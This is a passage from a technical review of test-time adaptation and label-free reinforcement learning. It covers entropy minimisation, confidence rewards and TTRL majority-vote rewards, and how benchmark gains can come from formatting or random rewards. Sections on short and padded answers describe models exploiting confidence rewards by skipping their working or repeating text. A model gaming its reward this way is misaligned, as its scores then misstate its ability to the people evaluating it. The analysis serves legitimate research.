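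EATA also adds a penalty on changes to the weights:

penalty = Σ ω_i (θ_i − θ_i⁰)²

Here θ_i is the current value of an adjustable weight, θ_i⁰ is its original value, and ω_i estimates how much the weight matters for ordinary images. The program computes ω_i in advance from a small set of ordinary images, using the model's own predictions as pseudo-labels. The penalty addresses the forgetting that the EATA paper found in Tent, which raised accuracy on corrupted images but lowered it on clean ones.

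The 2023 method, SAR, also filters by entropy. It would be more direct to remove the images with large gradients, since these seemed to set off the collapse, but gradient sizes vary so much between models and corruptions that no single threshold works. Entropy always lies between 0 and log C, where C is the number of classes. Some confident images with large gradients still pass the filter. To limit the damage they can do, SAR looks for weights around which the entropy surface is flat, so that a bad update changes the predictions less. It does so in three steps:

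1. It computes the entropy gradient at the current weights.
2. It moves the weights a fixed distance ρ in the direction that raises entropy fastest, and computes the gradient there.
3. It returns to the original position and applies the second gradient.

SAR also tracks a moving average of the entropy and restores the original weights if the average falls below a small threshold. Training minimizes entropy, but in practice very low entropy is also a sign that the model has collapsed.

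In the ImageNet-R tests with the Vision Transformer, SAR reached 52.0% accuracy with unbalanced classes and 53.1% with one image at a time. EATA reached 47.5% and 52.5%. A newer version of SAR, which also constrains the network's internal features, reached 56.2% and 62.8%. EATA can outperform SAR under milder conditions. *Uncertainty-Calibrated Test-Time Model Adaptation without Forgetting* (2024), which extends EATA, reports that in one such test EATA reached 61.8% with 32,524 gradient computations and SAR reached 55.5% with 72,446. Each of these comparisons comes from a paper that presents a new version of the winning method.

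### Long streams and periodic resets

Filters slow the drift towards predicting only a few classes, but a deployed model may see millions of images. *RDumb* (Press, Schneider and colleagues, 2023) introduced a benchmark to test whether the methods keep working for that long. Each run has 7.5 million images, ten times as many as the usual test, which presents the 15 ImageNet-C corruptions one after another. Every image has two corruptions, and one gradually weakens as the other strengthens. The benchmark adjusts their strengths to hold the accuracy of an unadapted ResNet-50 at about 34%, 17% or 2% for the easy, medium and hard versions. A falling score therefore reflects changes in the adapted model rather than harder images.

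They compared published methods with a very simple one of their own. RDumb uses EATA's filtered entropy loss, drops the penalty on weight changes, and restores the original weights after every 1,000 updates, or 64,000 images. The accuracies were:

| Method | Usual test | Easy | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No adaptation | 18.0% | 34.1% | 17.3% | 1.5% |
| New μ and σ only | 31.5% | 42.6% | 27.9% | 6.8% |
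| Tent | 15.6% | 3.9% | 1.4% | 0.5% |
| EATA without the penalty | 43.8% | 41.4% | 1.1% | 0.2% |
| EATA | 41.8% | 48.2% | 35.4% | 8.7% |
| RDumb | 46.5% | 49.3% | 38.9% | 9.6% |

Tent ended far below the model that never adapted. EATA without its penalty had excellent accuracy on the usual, shorter test but collapsed on the medium and hard streams. With the same loss, resetting the model every 1,000 updates raised accuracy on the medium stream from 1.1%, among the worst results, to 38.9%, the best. CoTTA, which restores a random 0.1% of the weights at every step, still fell to 7.7% on the medium stream, less than half the accuracy of the unadapted model.

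Of the published methods that update weights by gradient, only EATA stayed more accurate than the unadapted ResNet-50 on all three streams. But with a Vision Transformer, EATA also did worse than no adaptation on the medium stream, scoring 38.5% compared with 42.0%, while RDumb scored 50.2%. Strengthening the penalty did not help. EATA did slightly beat RDumb on two of the nine networks on the medium stream, and on the hard stream one network did better with no adaptation (9.3%) than with RDumb (8.0%).

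Resets work because entropy minimisation improves accuracy quickly and degrades it slowly. In tests on single corruptions, accuracy with the filtered loss peaked after about 12,500 images, or 200 updates, and then declined more slowly than it had risen. A model reset every 1,000 updates therefore spends most of its time near the peak. The exact interval matters little between 500 and 2,000 updates. Accuracy on a tuning set was 46.0% with resets every 500 updates, 46.7% with 1,000 and 46.4% with 2,000, but only 42.1% with 125.

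Press and colleagues also looked for a warning sign of collapse. Entropy minimisation makes the adjustable weights grow steadily, because larger weights give more extreme predictions. But the weights grew explosively only after accuracy had fallen, so monitoring their size would reveal the collapse too late.

*Rethinking the Teacher-Student Framework for Test-Time Adaptation* (2026) points out that accuracy drops sharply just after a reset, and that one fixed reset interval is unlikely to suit every case. It offers an alternative with comparable accuracy and no interval to tune. If readaptation after a reset takes about 200 of every 1,000 updates, roughly a fifth of the images are processed by a model that has not fully adapted. This hardly affects a benchmark's average accuracy over a long stream, but it could be a problem in a system such as a driving camera, where each prediction matters.

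### Confidence as a reward for language models

An image classifier makes one prediction per image, while a language model makes one for every token, each over a vocabulary of many thousands of tokens. A response of 1,000 tokens therefore has 1,000 entropies. To use confidence in reinforcement learning, the designer has to turn these into one number per response.

He, Zuo and colleagues (2026) set out the main choices in a common notation in *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?* RLVR stands for reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, the usual training with checkable answers. In the table below, n is the number of tokens in the response, π_t is the model's next-token distribution at position t, and π_t(y_t) is the probability the model gave to the token it produced.

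| Reward | Formula | Method |
|---|---|---|
| Token-level entropy | −(1/n) Σ H(π_t) | RENT, EM-RL |
| Whole-response entropy | (1/n) Σ log π_t(y_t) | EM-RL |
| Self-certainty | (1/n) Σ KL(U ‖ π_t) | Intuitor |
| Probability | π_1(y_1) × π_2(y_2) × … × π_n(y_n) | RLSC |

EM-RL comes from Agarwal and colleagues' *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Entropy Minimization in LLM Reasoning* (2025), RENT from Prabhudesai and colleagues (2025), and Intuitor from Zhao and colleagues' *Learning to Reason without External Rewards* (2025). RLSC, by Li and colleagues (2025), uses the plain probability of the response.

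The first reward uses the probabilities of all possible tokens at each position, while the second uses only the probability of the token sampled. Suppose that at some position the model gives 0.9 to the digit 4 and 0.1 to the digit 5. The entropy there is 0.33 whichever digit it samples, but the log-probability is −0.11 if it samples the 4 and −2.30 if it samples the 5. Token-level entropy therefore rewards responses in which the model put most of the probability on a few tokens at each position, while the whole-response version also penalises each unlikely choice. The second reward has "entropy" in its name because, without the division by n, its average over many sampled responses is minus the entropy of the distribution over whole responses.

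Self-certainty measures how far each prediction is from U, the uniform distribution that gives every token the same probability. The distance is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which for a vocabulary of V tokens works out as

KL(U ‖ π_t) = −log V − (1/V) Σ log π_t(v)

The sum weights every token v in the vocabulary equally, so the value depends mostly on how close to zero the model puts the probabilities of unlikely tokens. For example, with a vocabulary of four tokens, the prediction (0.90, 0.033, 0.033, 0.033) strongly favours one token, while (0.49, 0.49, 0.01, 0.01) splits almost all the probability evenly between two. The first is more confident as measured by entropy, where lower means more confident (0.43 compared with 0.79). The second has slightly higher self-certainty (1.27 compared with 1.19). A model can therefore earn a high self-certainty reward while still giving substantial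 probability to more than one token.

In all four methods, the program passes the number to the policy gradient in place of a gold reward. Tent computes the gradient of the entropy itself, but here confidence only ranks the sampled responses, and the update makes those with above-average confidence more likely. The effect is still to favour what the model already favours. For the whole-response reward, He and colleagues derive the best possible policy when the reward stays fixed and a penalty of strength β discourages drift from the starting model. Its probability for a response is proportional to

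π(y) × π(y)^(1/(βn))

where π(y) is the starting probability. If βn = 1, this squares the probabilities, so a response that was twice as likely as another of the same length becomes four times as likely. This is one case of a general tendency to sharpening, moving probability towards answers the model already favours, which all these rewards share.

Yang and colleagues warn that rewards based on a model's own certainty are more exposed to miscalibration and exploitation because they rely on less independent evidence. Responses also vary in length, unlike an image's class label, and both kinds of exploitation that He and colleagues observed involve length.

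### Short answers and padded answers

He and colleagues compared the four confidence rewards and majority voting on Qwen3-1.7B-Base, a 1.7-billion-parameter model not yet trained to follow instructions. They trained it for one pass over about 17,000 mathematics problems, with settings tuned separately for each reward, and tested it on three sets of competition questions. They tracked accuracy, entropy and response length.

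With the probability reward, the responses became very short. Each extra token multiplies the reward by a number below 1, so longer responses earn less even when every token is nearly certain. If each token has a probability of 0.95, the total probability is 0.077 for a 50-token response and 0.0059 for a 100-token one. A model trained this way learns to skip the working. Its entropy fell, so it was more confident by that measure, but its answers were too brief to be useful.

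With both entropy rewards, the model had the opposite problem and padded its responses with repeated text. These rewards are averages over tokens, and repetition is easy to predict. Suppose a response of 400 tokens has an average log-probability of −0.30. If the model adds 400 tokens of repetition at −0.01 each, the average rises to −0.155. The reward is now almost halfway to its maximum of 0, but the reasoning is unchanged. A response that keeps repeating itself may also reach the length limit, 7,168 tokens in these runs, before it gives a final answer.

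He and colleagues suggest that normalising for length, for example by taking the geometric mean of the token probabilities, would probably reduce the bias towards brevity. But the logarithm of that geometric mean is the average log-probability, which is the whole-response reward in the table. The normalised reward would therefore rank responses in the same order as the reward that led to padding. Dividing by length cannot fix both the bias towards brevity and the padding, because a confidence score for the whole text can improve through changes unrelated to the answer.

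Self-certainty was the most stable of the confidence rewards. It declined slowly and did not collapse within the single pass, and changing the number of rollouts made little difference. He and colleagues attribute this to the reward's comparison of the model's predictions with a uniform distribution, which pushes the model less hard than maximising probability directly. This may not fully explain the stability, since self-certainty is also averaged over tokens and repetitive text should raise it too. Accuracy also improved little, so the reward may have been stable partly because it changed the model so little.

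Tuning delayed the failures of the other three without preventing them. They collapsed sooner when 16 or more rollouts were sampled per question, and when each batch was split into many small updates, so that most updates used responses from an earlier version of the model. A penalty on drift from the starting model made almost no difference, much as a stronger penalty did not fix EATA's failure on the Vision Transformer. These findings come from one small model and one subject, and He and colleagues found that the same kind of training lasts much longer before collapsing on some models than on others.

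Rewarding confidence may also harm reasoning in another way. In *No Free Lunch* (2025), Zhang and colleagues attribute the early gains from such rewards to better answer formats and the later losses to the disappearance of high-entropy transition words, which support reasoning. He and colleagues object that, in their tests, models that started with higher entropy did worse and collapsed sooner. But they compared different models trained with majority voting, which does not show whether losing these words harms a given model.

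Majority voting also declined slowly in the five-way comparison. Its reward depends only on the final answer, so making a response shorter, more repetitive or more fluent does not directly increase the reward.

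## How a majority vote becomes a reward

Zuo and colleagues published TTRL, the majority-vote method behind their AIME 2024 result, in April 2025. On each pass through the test questions, the program takes these steps for every question:

1. It samples 64 rollouts from the current model.
2. It extracts the final answer from each rollout.
3. It counts the answers and takes the most frequent one as the pseudo-label.
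4. It gives a rollout a reward of 1 if its answer matches the pseudo-label and 0 if not.
5. It keeps 32 of the 64 rollouts and uses their rewards for a GRPO update.

On the next pass, the changed model produces 64 new rollouts and the program takes a new vote. If a_i is the final answer of rollout i and â is the pseudo-label, then

â = the answer a with the largest value of Σ 1[a_i = a]

r_i = 1 if a_i = â, and 0 otherwise

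Here 1[…] equals 1 when the statement inside is true and 0 when it is false, and the sum runs over all 64 rollouts.

The majority-vote reward has the same form as one from an answer key, so it does not require a particular training algorithm. On MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems, Zuo and colleagues got almost the same training curves with GRPO, PPO, and PRIME, an algorithm that also scores the steps within a response.

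### Rollouts, temperature and passes

Voting with all 64 rollouts makes the label more stable, and training on only half of them saves computation. Even a vote of 64 can miss the model's most probable answer. Suppose a model gives the right answer 30% of the time, one particular wrong answer 25% of the time, and various other answers the rest of the time. The wrong answer beats the right one in about 40% of votes with 16 rollouts and about 30% with 64, counting half of the ties as wins. More rollouts would bring this error rate close to zero. They would not help when the model favours a wrong answer, because a vote converges to the model's most probable answer whether or not it is right (Wilson, Huang and Huang, *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients*, 2026).

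The sampling temperature controls how varied the rollouts are. At 1.0 the program samples tokens with the model's own probabilities, and at lower values it favours likely tokens more strongly. Zuo and colleagues used 1.0 for the Qwen2.5-Math models and for models already trained to reason at length, and 0.6 for the others. They argue that the higher setting lets a model explore more of what it already knows, which matters most on hard questions. In their failed runs on AIME 2024, which used an unsuitable temperature or batch size, entropy stayed high throughout training, so a user could notice this kind of failure without knowing any answers.

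Zuo and colleagues used 10 passes for MATH-500, 30 for a set of problems from the American Mathematics Competitions (AMC), and 80 for AIME 2024, because small and difficult sets need more exploration. At 64 rollouts per pass, 80 passes amount to 5,120 rollouts for each AIME question, or 153,600 for all thirty, compared with 1,920 for a single vote on each question with the unchanged model.

### Extracting the answers

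The vote works only if a program can find the final answer in each response and tell whether two answers are the same. For mathematics, researchers usually instruct the model to put its answer inside a box, using a standard formatting command. Wilson and colleagues' program reads the last box within the final 400 characters of the response.

Some responses have no readable answer. In Wilson and colleagues' version, these responses do not vote and earn a reward of 0. This rule matters a great deal early in training. At the first step of one of their runs with Qwen3-4B-Base, a 4-billion-parameter model, a third of the responses had no readable answer. The leading answer averaged 38% of the readable answers, or about a quarter of all responses. If the program had counted "no answer" as an answer, "no answer" would have won many of the votes.

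The same rule encourages the model to finish its responses in the required format. In that run, which used gold rewards, the share of readable responses rose from 67% to 84% in eight steps, while the share of questions with a correct majority answer hardly changed (34% and 35%). Length can also affect the reward indirectly, because a response that reaches the length limit before giving an answer cannot match the vote. This may be one reason responses to the easiest MATH-500 problems shrank from an average of 2,339 tokens to 624 when Zuo and colleagues trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model with a limit of 3,072 tokens.

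Shafayat and colleagues published Self-Rewarded Training, which uses the same reward, a month after TTRL. Their program samples 32 rollouts per question and uses all of them for both the vote and the update. Labelled reinforcement learning commonly samples 16 to 64 anyway, so the vote requires no significant extra computation. If none of a question's rollouts has a readable answer, the program drops that question from the update. Their main experiments use RLOO, an algorithm that compares each reward with the average of the others in its group and does not divide by the standard deviation.

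### Fresh votes and fixed votes

Earlier methods of self-training on voted answers usually sampled responses from the original model, kept those that agreed with the majority, and fine-tuned the model to imitate them. Because the labels come from a single round of voting, Zuo and colleagues treat the original model's majority-vote accuracy as the natural upper limit for such training.

TTRL differs from this fine-tuning in two ways. Its policy gradient makes responses that disagree with the vote less likely, whereas fine-tuning leaves them out. TTRL also takes a new vote on every pass, so if the model improves, its labels can too. Zuo and colleagues consider this second difference essential, and report final scores above the original model's majority accuracy.

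Shafayat and colleagues tested whether the majority vote needs to be repeated during training. They labelled the data once, by majority vote with the original Qwen2.5-Math-7B, and ran reinforcement learning against those fixed labels. Training was steadier than with repeated votes, and accuracy was about the same. The model still generated new responses and learned from disagreement with the labels, so those parts of the method may matter more than updating the labels.

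Wilson and colleagues found a clearer advantage for new votes in a single update. After 20 training steps, they labelled the same responses from Qwen3-4B-Base once with the current model's votes and once with the original model's votes. The two sets of labels were almost equally accurate, with a correct majority on 35% and 33% of questions. However, the current votes reproduced 98% of the gold-reward update and the old votes 63%, counting only the part of each update that pointed in the same direction as the gold-reward update. One likely reason is that an old label can match few or none of the current model's responses, and a label that matches none produces no training signal.

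The two results are compatible. A smaller update in much the same direction acts roughly like a lower learning rate, so training on fixed labels could take longer and still reach a similar accuracy. The experiments also used different models, and neither shows that TTRL's gains depend on repeating the vote.

### The "Lucky Hit" argument

Zuo and colleagues had to explain why TTRL improved scores on AIME 2024 even though most of its early labels were wrong. When they began training Qwen2.5-Math-7B, label accuracy was only 37%, so the majority vote chose a wrong answer on about 19 of the 30 questions. Reward accuracy, the share of rollouts that received the correct reward, was 92%.

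Rewards can be more accurate than the labels they are based on, because a wrong label can still produce correct rewards. Suppose the true answer is 204, the majority answer is 110, and a rollout ends in 73. The rollout gets a reward of 0 because it disagrees with the label, and it would also have gotten 0 if the label were correct. Zuo and colleagues call this a "Lucky Hit". It happens often when wrong answers are scattered, as they were at the start of training, when the most frequent answer made up only 16.6% of the model's answers. Later in training, label accuracy rarely exceeded 50%, but reward accuracy stayed above 75%.

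A Lucky Hit requires the rollout itself to be wrong. In an example from He and colleagues, a correct minority response earns 0 when the vote is wrong, and they call this reward appropriate. By their own definition of reward accuracy, the 0 is an error, because the gold reward for that response is 1.

If the vote is right, every rollout on the question gets the correct reward. If it is wrong, let f be the share of rollouts that give the majority answer and c the share that give the true one. Both groups get the wrong reward, and everyone else gets the right one:

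reward accuracy on a question with a wrong label = 1 − f − c

The 92% figure therefore partly reflects how scattered the answers were. The 8% of rewards that were incorrect all came from the 63% of questions with wrong labels, so f + c averaged only about 13% on those questions.

*TR-ICRL* (2026) reports a similar gap for a method that puts the rewards into the model's prompt. Label accuracy was 16.56% on AIME 2024 and 20.00% on AIME 2025, while reward accuracy was 71.71% and 73.33%. The paper treats this as evidence of a reliable learning signal, much as Zuo and colleagues do.

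### A group of 64 with a wrong majority

Consider a question on which 11 of the 64 rollouts share a wrong answer, 4 are right, and the other 49 give scattered wrong answers. The vote chooses the wrong answer shared by the 11. For simplicity, suppose that all 64 rollouts go into the update:

| Rollouts | Gold reward | Reward from the vote | Advantage with gold reward | Advantage with the vote |
|---|---|---|---|---|
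| 11 with the same wrong answer | 0 | 1 | −0.26 | +2.20 |
| 4 with the right answer | 1 | 0 | +3.87 | −0.46 |
| 49 with scattered wrong answers | 0 | 0 | −0.26 | −0.46 |

Reward accuracy is 49/64, or about 77%. But every positive reward goes to a wrong answer, and the update makes the right answer less likely. GRPO discourages the 4 right responses as strongly as the 49 scattered wrong ones, because all of them get a reward of 0.

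Giving every rollout a reward of 0 would be more accurate here. It would match the gold reward on 60 of the 64, or 94%, but the model would learn nothing because all the advantages would be zero. The same comparison makes the 92% figure for AIME 2024 less impressive. Before training, 12.9% of single responses were right, so a reward that was always 0 would have been about 87% accurate. This is approximate because Zuo and colleagues measured the 12.9% at a lower temperature than they used for the training rollouts. Still, most of the 92% reflects how rarely the model was right. Zuo and colleagues note that, paradoxically, a weaker model can have more accurate rewards, but they treat this as a strength of the method.

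For a single question, the accuracy of the label matters much more. All the rollouts that earn a reward share one answer, so the positive rewards are either all right or all wrong. High reward accuracy alone does not show that the update helps the model with that question. The update could still help with other questions, since the model uses the same weights for all of them. Wilson and colleagues find that errors from different questions largely cancel out.

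GRPO's magnification of rare rewards favours weak majorities. Yan, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *What If Consensus Lies?*, show that if a share f of the group earns a reward of 1, each of those rollouts has the advantage

A = √((1 − f) / f)

With f = 11/64 this gives the +2.20 in the table. A majority of 90% would get only +0.33 per rollout. Yan and colleagues argue that a few responses with a doubtful label can therefore have a disproportionate influence on the model. The weak majority has fewer rollouts, which offsets part of this. Multiplying the advantage by the number of rollouts gives a total of about 24 for the 11 rollouts and 19 for a 90% majority of the same group, a much smaller gap than the one per rollout. The total is highest, at 32, when half the rollouts agree.

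When wrong answers are concentrated, reward accuracy falls sharply. In an example from *TRUER* (2026), 18 of 32 responses share a wrong answer, 10 are right and 4 give other wrong answers. Only those 4 get the correct reward, so reward accuracy is 12.5%. Each right response has an advantage of −1.13, compared with −0.46 in the scattered group. Scattered errors therefore reduce the penalty on each right answer but don't reverse it. For this reason, *TRUER* considers reward accuracy together with the retention of correct rewards, the number of groups that still provide a signal, and the model's actual performance.

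### Multiple-choice questions

When a question has four options, wrong answers can be spread across only three. If every rollout picks one of the four, the majority answer gets at least a quarter of the votes. When that answer is wrong, reward accuracy on the question is at most two-thirds, and it reaches two-thirds only if no rollout is right and the three wrong options tie.

Suppose 22 of 64 rollouts choose a wrong option, 18 choose the right one, and the other two options get 13 and 11. Only the 24 rollouts that chose those other two options get the correct reward, so reward accuracy is 37.5%, about half that of the scattered group. The wrong option's lead of four votes is enough to give each of the 18 right responses, more than a quarter of the total, an advantage of −0.72.

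A short list of options also makes it easier to be right by luck. A response with faulty reasoning can still end with the correct letter and earn the same reward as a sound one. Gold rewards have this problem too, but in a vote it also makes agreement on a letter weaker evidence of correct reasoning than agreement on a three-digit number.

The evidence on multiple-choice questions is mixed and comes mainly from GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions with four options. Zuo and colleagues found that TTRL lowered Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score from 29.1% to 27.7%, though their other models gained between 1 and 5 points. *TTVS* (Bai, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports larger gains from TTRL, including a rise from 26.3% to 43.0% for Qwen3-4B. One of the smaller models in that paper went from 13.1% to 22.2%, which is still below the 25% expected from guessing. A score that low suggests that many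 of the model's responses had no readable answer, so part of the gain may come from better formatting.

### Answers in free text

Even in mathematics and physics, the same answer can take several forms. If 20 rollouts are correct but 8 give 1/2, 7 give 0.5 and 5 give 50%, a program that compares the exact text will count three different answers, and a wrong answer with 9 votes will win. Yan and colleagues saw a similar problem on Minerva, a set of physics-based problems, where differences in rounding and equivalent formulas split the votes for correct solutions. Mathematical software can recognise many such equivalents, though the right tolerance for rounding depends on the question.

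Two good essays, explanations or pieces of advice are very unlikely to match exactly. If all 64 responses are different, each has one vote, and the winner depends on the rule for ties. Wilson and colleagues' rule chooses the tied answer that appears first in the group, so the first response would get a reward of 1 and the other 63 would get 0. GRPO would then give the first response an advantage of +7.9 only because of its position.

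Voting on free text requires another way to decide when two responses agree, such as a second model that groups them by meaning. The reward then depends on how broad those groups are. With broad groups, a correct explanation and a subtly wrong one may count as the same answer, while narrow groups bring back the problem of split votes. TTRL's experiments don't test this, and Zuo and colleagues leave open-ended tasks to future work.

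## What the reported gains show

Zuo and colleagues list results for 12 models, each trained separately on each benchmark. The table gives the average accuracy of single responses before and after TTRL for six of them, in percent:

| Model | AIME 2024 | AMC | MATH-500 | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 12.9 → 40.2 | 35.6 → 68.1 | 46.7 → 83.4 | 29.1 → 27.7 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 7.9 → 24.0 | 32.6 → 59.3 | 55.8 → 83.2 | 33.2 → 37.7 |
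| Qwen3-8B | 26.9 → 46.7 | 57.8 → 69.1 | 82.3 → 89.3 | 48.1 → 53.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 4.6 → 10.0 | 23.3 → 32.3 | 48.6 → 63.7 | 30.8 → 34.1 |
| Mistral-Nemo-Instruct | 0.8 → 0 | 15.4 → 24.8 | 40.8 → 51.0 | not reported |
| DeepSeek-R1-LLaMA-8B | 51.7 → 69.2 | 81.6 → 88.9 | 89.6 → 90.9 | not reported |

Only two scores fell across the 12 models: Qwen2.5-Math-7B's on GPQA and Mistral-Nemo's on AIME 2024. On MATH-500, Alibaba's four Qwen2.5 models gained 20 to 40 points, while the Llama, Mistral and DeepSeek models gained 1 to 18. On AIME 2024, most models outside the Qwen family answered very few questions correctly before or after training. The exception is DeepSeek-R1-LLaMA-8B, which had already learned to reason at length.

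In the abstract published at the NeurIPS 2025 machine-learning conference, Zuo and colleagues still report an increase of about 211% for Qwen2.5-Math-7B on AIME 2024.

### Comparisons with voting and with true answers

Zuo and colleagues claim that TTRL surpasses majority voting with the original model. Wilson and colleagues cite their result for Qwen2.5-Math-7B on MATH-500, where the accuracy of a majority vote over 64 responses (maj@64) rose from 66.4% to 85.2% after training. Single responses from the trained model were 83.4% accurate, much higher than the original model's 66.4% with voting. Voting added only about two points to the trained model's accuracy, compared with about 20 for the original.

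The margin over voting looks much smaller on AIME 2024. When training began, the original model's vote was right on 37% of the questions, or about 11 of the 30, and the final pass@1 was 40.2%, or about 12. Zuo and colleagues describe the margin as considerable on every benchmark, so the comparison may depend on the sampling temperature, which was higher in training than in their main evaluation.

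They also claim that TTRL nearly matches reinforcement learning on the true answers to the test questions. In their test of Qwen2.5-Math-7B on MATH-500, the two accuracy curves stayed close together. In a more recent comparison, Wilson and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B-Base on separate problems for 20 steps, with either majority-vote or gold rewards, and tested both versions on MATH-500. Majority-vote rewards raised the accuracy of single responses by 23.7 points, almost as much as the 26.2 points from gold rewards. But they raised maj@64 only from 74.7% to 77.2%, about a quarter of the gain from gold rewards, which raised it to 84.5%.

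The third claim is that the gains transfer. Zuo and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on one benchmark, tested it on the others, and found substantial improvements on all of them. They take this as evidence against overfitting to the training questions. The transfer does not show what the model learned, because a habit such as finishing every answer would also transfer.

Shafayat and colleagues applied Self-Rewarded Training to test sets and describe the maj@32 gains over voting with the original model as limited but noticeable, and larger on larger test sets. On AIME 2024, accuracy soon levelled off. By the end, the model gave the same answer in nearly all its rollouts for a question, which left almost no training signal. They suggest that this is why accuracy stayed high on such a small set, although longer training on large collections can make it collapse.

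### Learning to finish and format answers

A base model, one trained only to continue text, can work out the right answer and still be marked wrong. It may keep writing until it reaches the length limit, or put the answer somewhere the scoring program does not check. Training that fixes these problems raises the score even if the model is no better at mathematics.

Zuo and colleagues' own results suggest that this happened. They split MATH-500 into its five difficulty levels and trained Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B separately on each:

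| Level | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Mean tokens before | Mean tokens after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (easiest) | 25.9% | 71.2% | 2,339 | 624 |
| 2 | 33.0% | 76.2% | 2,125 | 614 |
| 3 | 36.3% | 76.3% | 2,121 | 672 |
| 4 | 32.5% | 58.7% | 1,775 | 784 |
| 5 (hardest) | 22.3% | 39.2% | 1,751 | 985 |

Before training, the model wrote its longest responses to the easiest questions, and did worse on them than on levels 2, 3 and 4. A lack of mathematical ability can't explain that pattern. After training, it wrote longer responses to harder questions, as one would expect.

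The length limit was 3,072 tokens. If the completed responses to the easiest questions averaged 624 tokens before training and all the others ran to the limit, about 70% of the responses would have to run to the limit to produce the observed mean of 2,339 tokens. This is a rough estimate, since some of the long responses may have ended on their own.

Zuo and colleagues instead point to the smaller gains on harder questions, which they attribute to the model's lack of prior knowledge. This pattern is also compatible with the formatting explanation, because a model that learns to stop on time will gain most on questions it could already solve.

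Shao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Spurious Rewards*, tested the effect of format directly. They rewarded Qwen2.5-Math-7B for any response with something in the answer box, correct or not. Accuracy on MATH-500 rose by 13.8 points, nearly half of the 29.1 points gained when they rewarded only correct answers in the same training.

Low starting scores make such gains easy to obtain. The note *Spurious Rewards and Spurious Prompts* reports that an irrelevant prompt raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's MATH-500 score by 19.4 points over the default prompt, without any training. In *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025), Wu, Zhang and colleagues found that Alibaba's official chat template, the fixed text placed around each question, sharply lowered the scores of two Qwen base models. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu examined seven popular papers on reinforcement learning for language models, including *Spurious Rewards*,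 and concluded that most of them reported starting scores well below Alibaba's official figures.

Alibaba's own instruction-tuned version of Qwen2.5-Math-7B is a useful comparison. When each model chose the most probable token at every step, Alibaba's version scored 83.6% on MATH-500 and the TTRL model scored 84.2%. On that benchmark, TTRL brought the base model to about the level Alibaba had reached with ordinary further training. On AIME 2024, the TTRL model scored 43.3% and Alibaba's version scored 16.7%, but the TTRL model had trained on those thirty questions and Alibaba's version had not.

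Lyu (2026), in *Same Answer, New Box*, separated changes in format from changes in answers by scoring the same stored responses twice. The main comparison used four pairs of public 7-billion-parameter models, each consisting of a base model and a version trained on mathematics with true answers. The first scoring used a set of programs copied from public code, which mostly looked for a boxed answer first. The second used a program that accepted an answer either in a box or in the text. On ARC-Challenge, a set of multiple-choice science questions, one pair gained 30.6 points under one of the public programs and 9.8 under the second scoring. Over three multiple-choice benchmarks, the average gain was 22.5 points under the first scoring and 4.0 under the second, so 82% of the original gain came from the format.

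On MATH-500 and GSM8K, by contrast, moving answers into boxes accounted for almost none of the gain in mathematics, because between 96% and 97% of the responses with a readable answer had a box both before and after training. These percentages leave out responses with no readable answer, so they don't measure how much the models gained by learning to finish their responses. Lyu also found almost no format gain in one pair of 32-billion-parameter models with a different training recipe, where the base model already used the box when asked.

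Better formatting is unlikely to explain every TTRL result. DeepSeek-R1-LLaMA-8B could already write complete solutions, with a limit of 32,768 tokens, yet it gained 17.5 points on AIME 2024. Formatting also doesn't easily explain why single responses from Qwen2.5-Math-7B after training scored higher on MATH-500 than the original model's vote. If the voting program ignores unreadable responses, 64 attempts should usually include enough complete ones for a meaningful vote.

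### Gains from random and wrong rewards

Even a large gain on Qwen2.5-Math-7B does not show that the rewards were informative. Shao and colleagues trained this model for 300 steps on a separate collection of mathematics problems, using five different rewards, and tested it on MATH-500, where it had scored 49.4% before training.

| Reward of 1 for | Gain on MATH-500 |
|---|---|
| Matching the true answer | 29.1 points |
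| Matching the original model's majority answer | 27.1 points |
| Matching a majority answer known to be wrong | 24.1 points |
| Nothing in particular, with a 50% chance for every response | 21.4 points |
| Putting any answer in the box | 13.8 points |

For the third reward, the program kept only the questions on which the original model's vote was wrong and rewarded responses that matched the wrong answer. Such labels should do the most harm in TTRL, yet training on them alone achieved almost nine-tenths of the gain from majority voting. Random rewards, which carry no information, achieved almost four-fifths of that gain, only 5.7 points less than majority voting on this model.

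It is not obvious how random rewards can teach anything. If the rewards have nothing to do with the responses, the updates should cancel out on average. Shao and colleagues attribute the effect to clipping, GRPO's limit on how far a token's probability can move. A numerical example shows how this can favour likely tokens. Suppose the limits are 20% above and below the old probability:

- A token with an old probability of 0.1 reaches a limit at 0.12 or 0.08. Past the upper limit, training ignores further upward pushes but accepts downward ones, and past the lower limit it does the reverse. The two effects tend to balance.
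- A token with an old probability of 0.9 would reach its upper limit at 1.08, which is impossible. Only the lower limit, at 0.72, can ever apply, and past it training accepts only upward pushes. On average, this favours the token.

Oertell, Zhan and colleagues observed a similar bias in a much simpler setting with two actions equally good on average. GRPO drifted towards whichever action the model had preferred at the start. REINFORCE, the standard policy gradient without GRPO's changes, behaved as expected.

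For Qwen2.5-Math-7B, one of the favoured habits is writing Python code as part of the reasoning, even though nothing runs the code. Before training, about 65% of its MATH-500 responses contained code. Those responses were correct 60.9% of the time, compared with 28.0% for the others. Training with the uninformative rewards raised the share of responses containing code to about 90%.

This habit can explain only part of the improvement. If the accuracy of each type of response had stayed the same, raising the share from 65% to 90% would have added about 8 points to the score. Even a share of 100% would have added only 11.5 points, compared with the 21.4 gained from random rewards. One or both types of response must also have become more accurate, perhaps because more of them reached a readable answer.

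The mechanism is still in dispute. *Checking the Checkers* (2026) reviews the debate and describes a competing view that the clipping bias is too small to matter and that stronger models benefit because random rewards do them less damage. The evidence for this view includes gains from random rewards on models outside the Qwen family. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) tested whether the quality of the responses was the whole explanation. The experiment gave the same responses, with the same random rewards, to two saved versions of OLMo-2-7B, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI. One version was from the end of the model's initial training and the other from slightly later. The results differed, so what the model had learned beforehand must also matter.

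Majority votes may still be informative. Random rewards generally failed to improve Llama and OLMo models in Shao and colleagues' experiments, so any gain from voting on those models is better evidence that the votes help. On Qwen2.5-Math-7B, neither a large gain nor a close match with gold rewards is strong evidence that the votes help, because almost any reward produces most of the gain.

### Questions the model may have seen before

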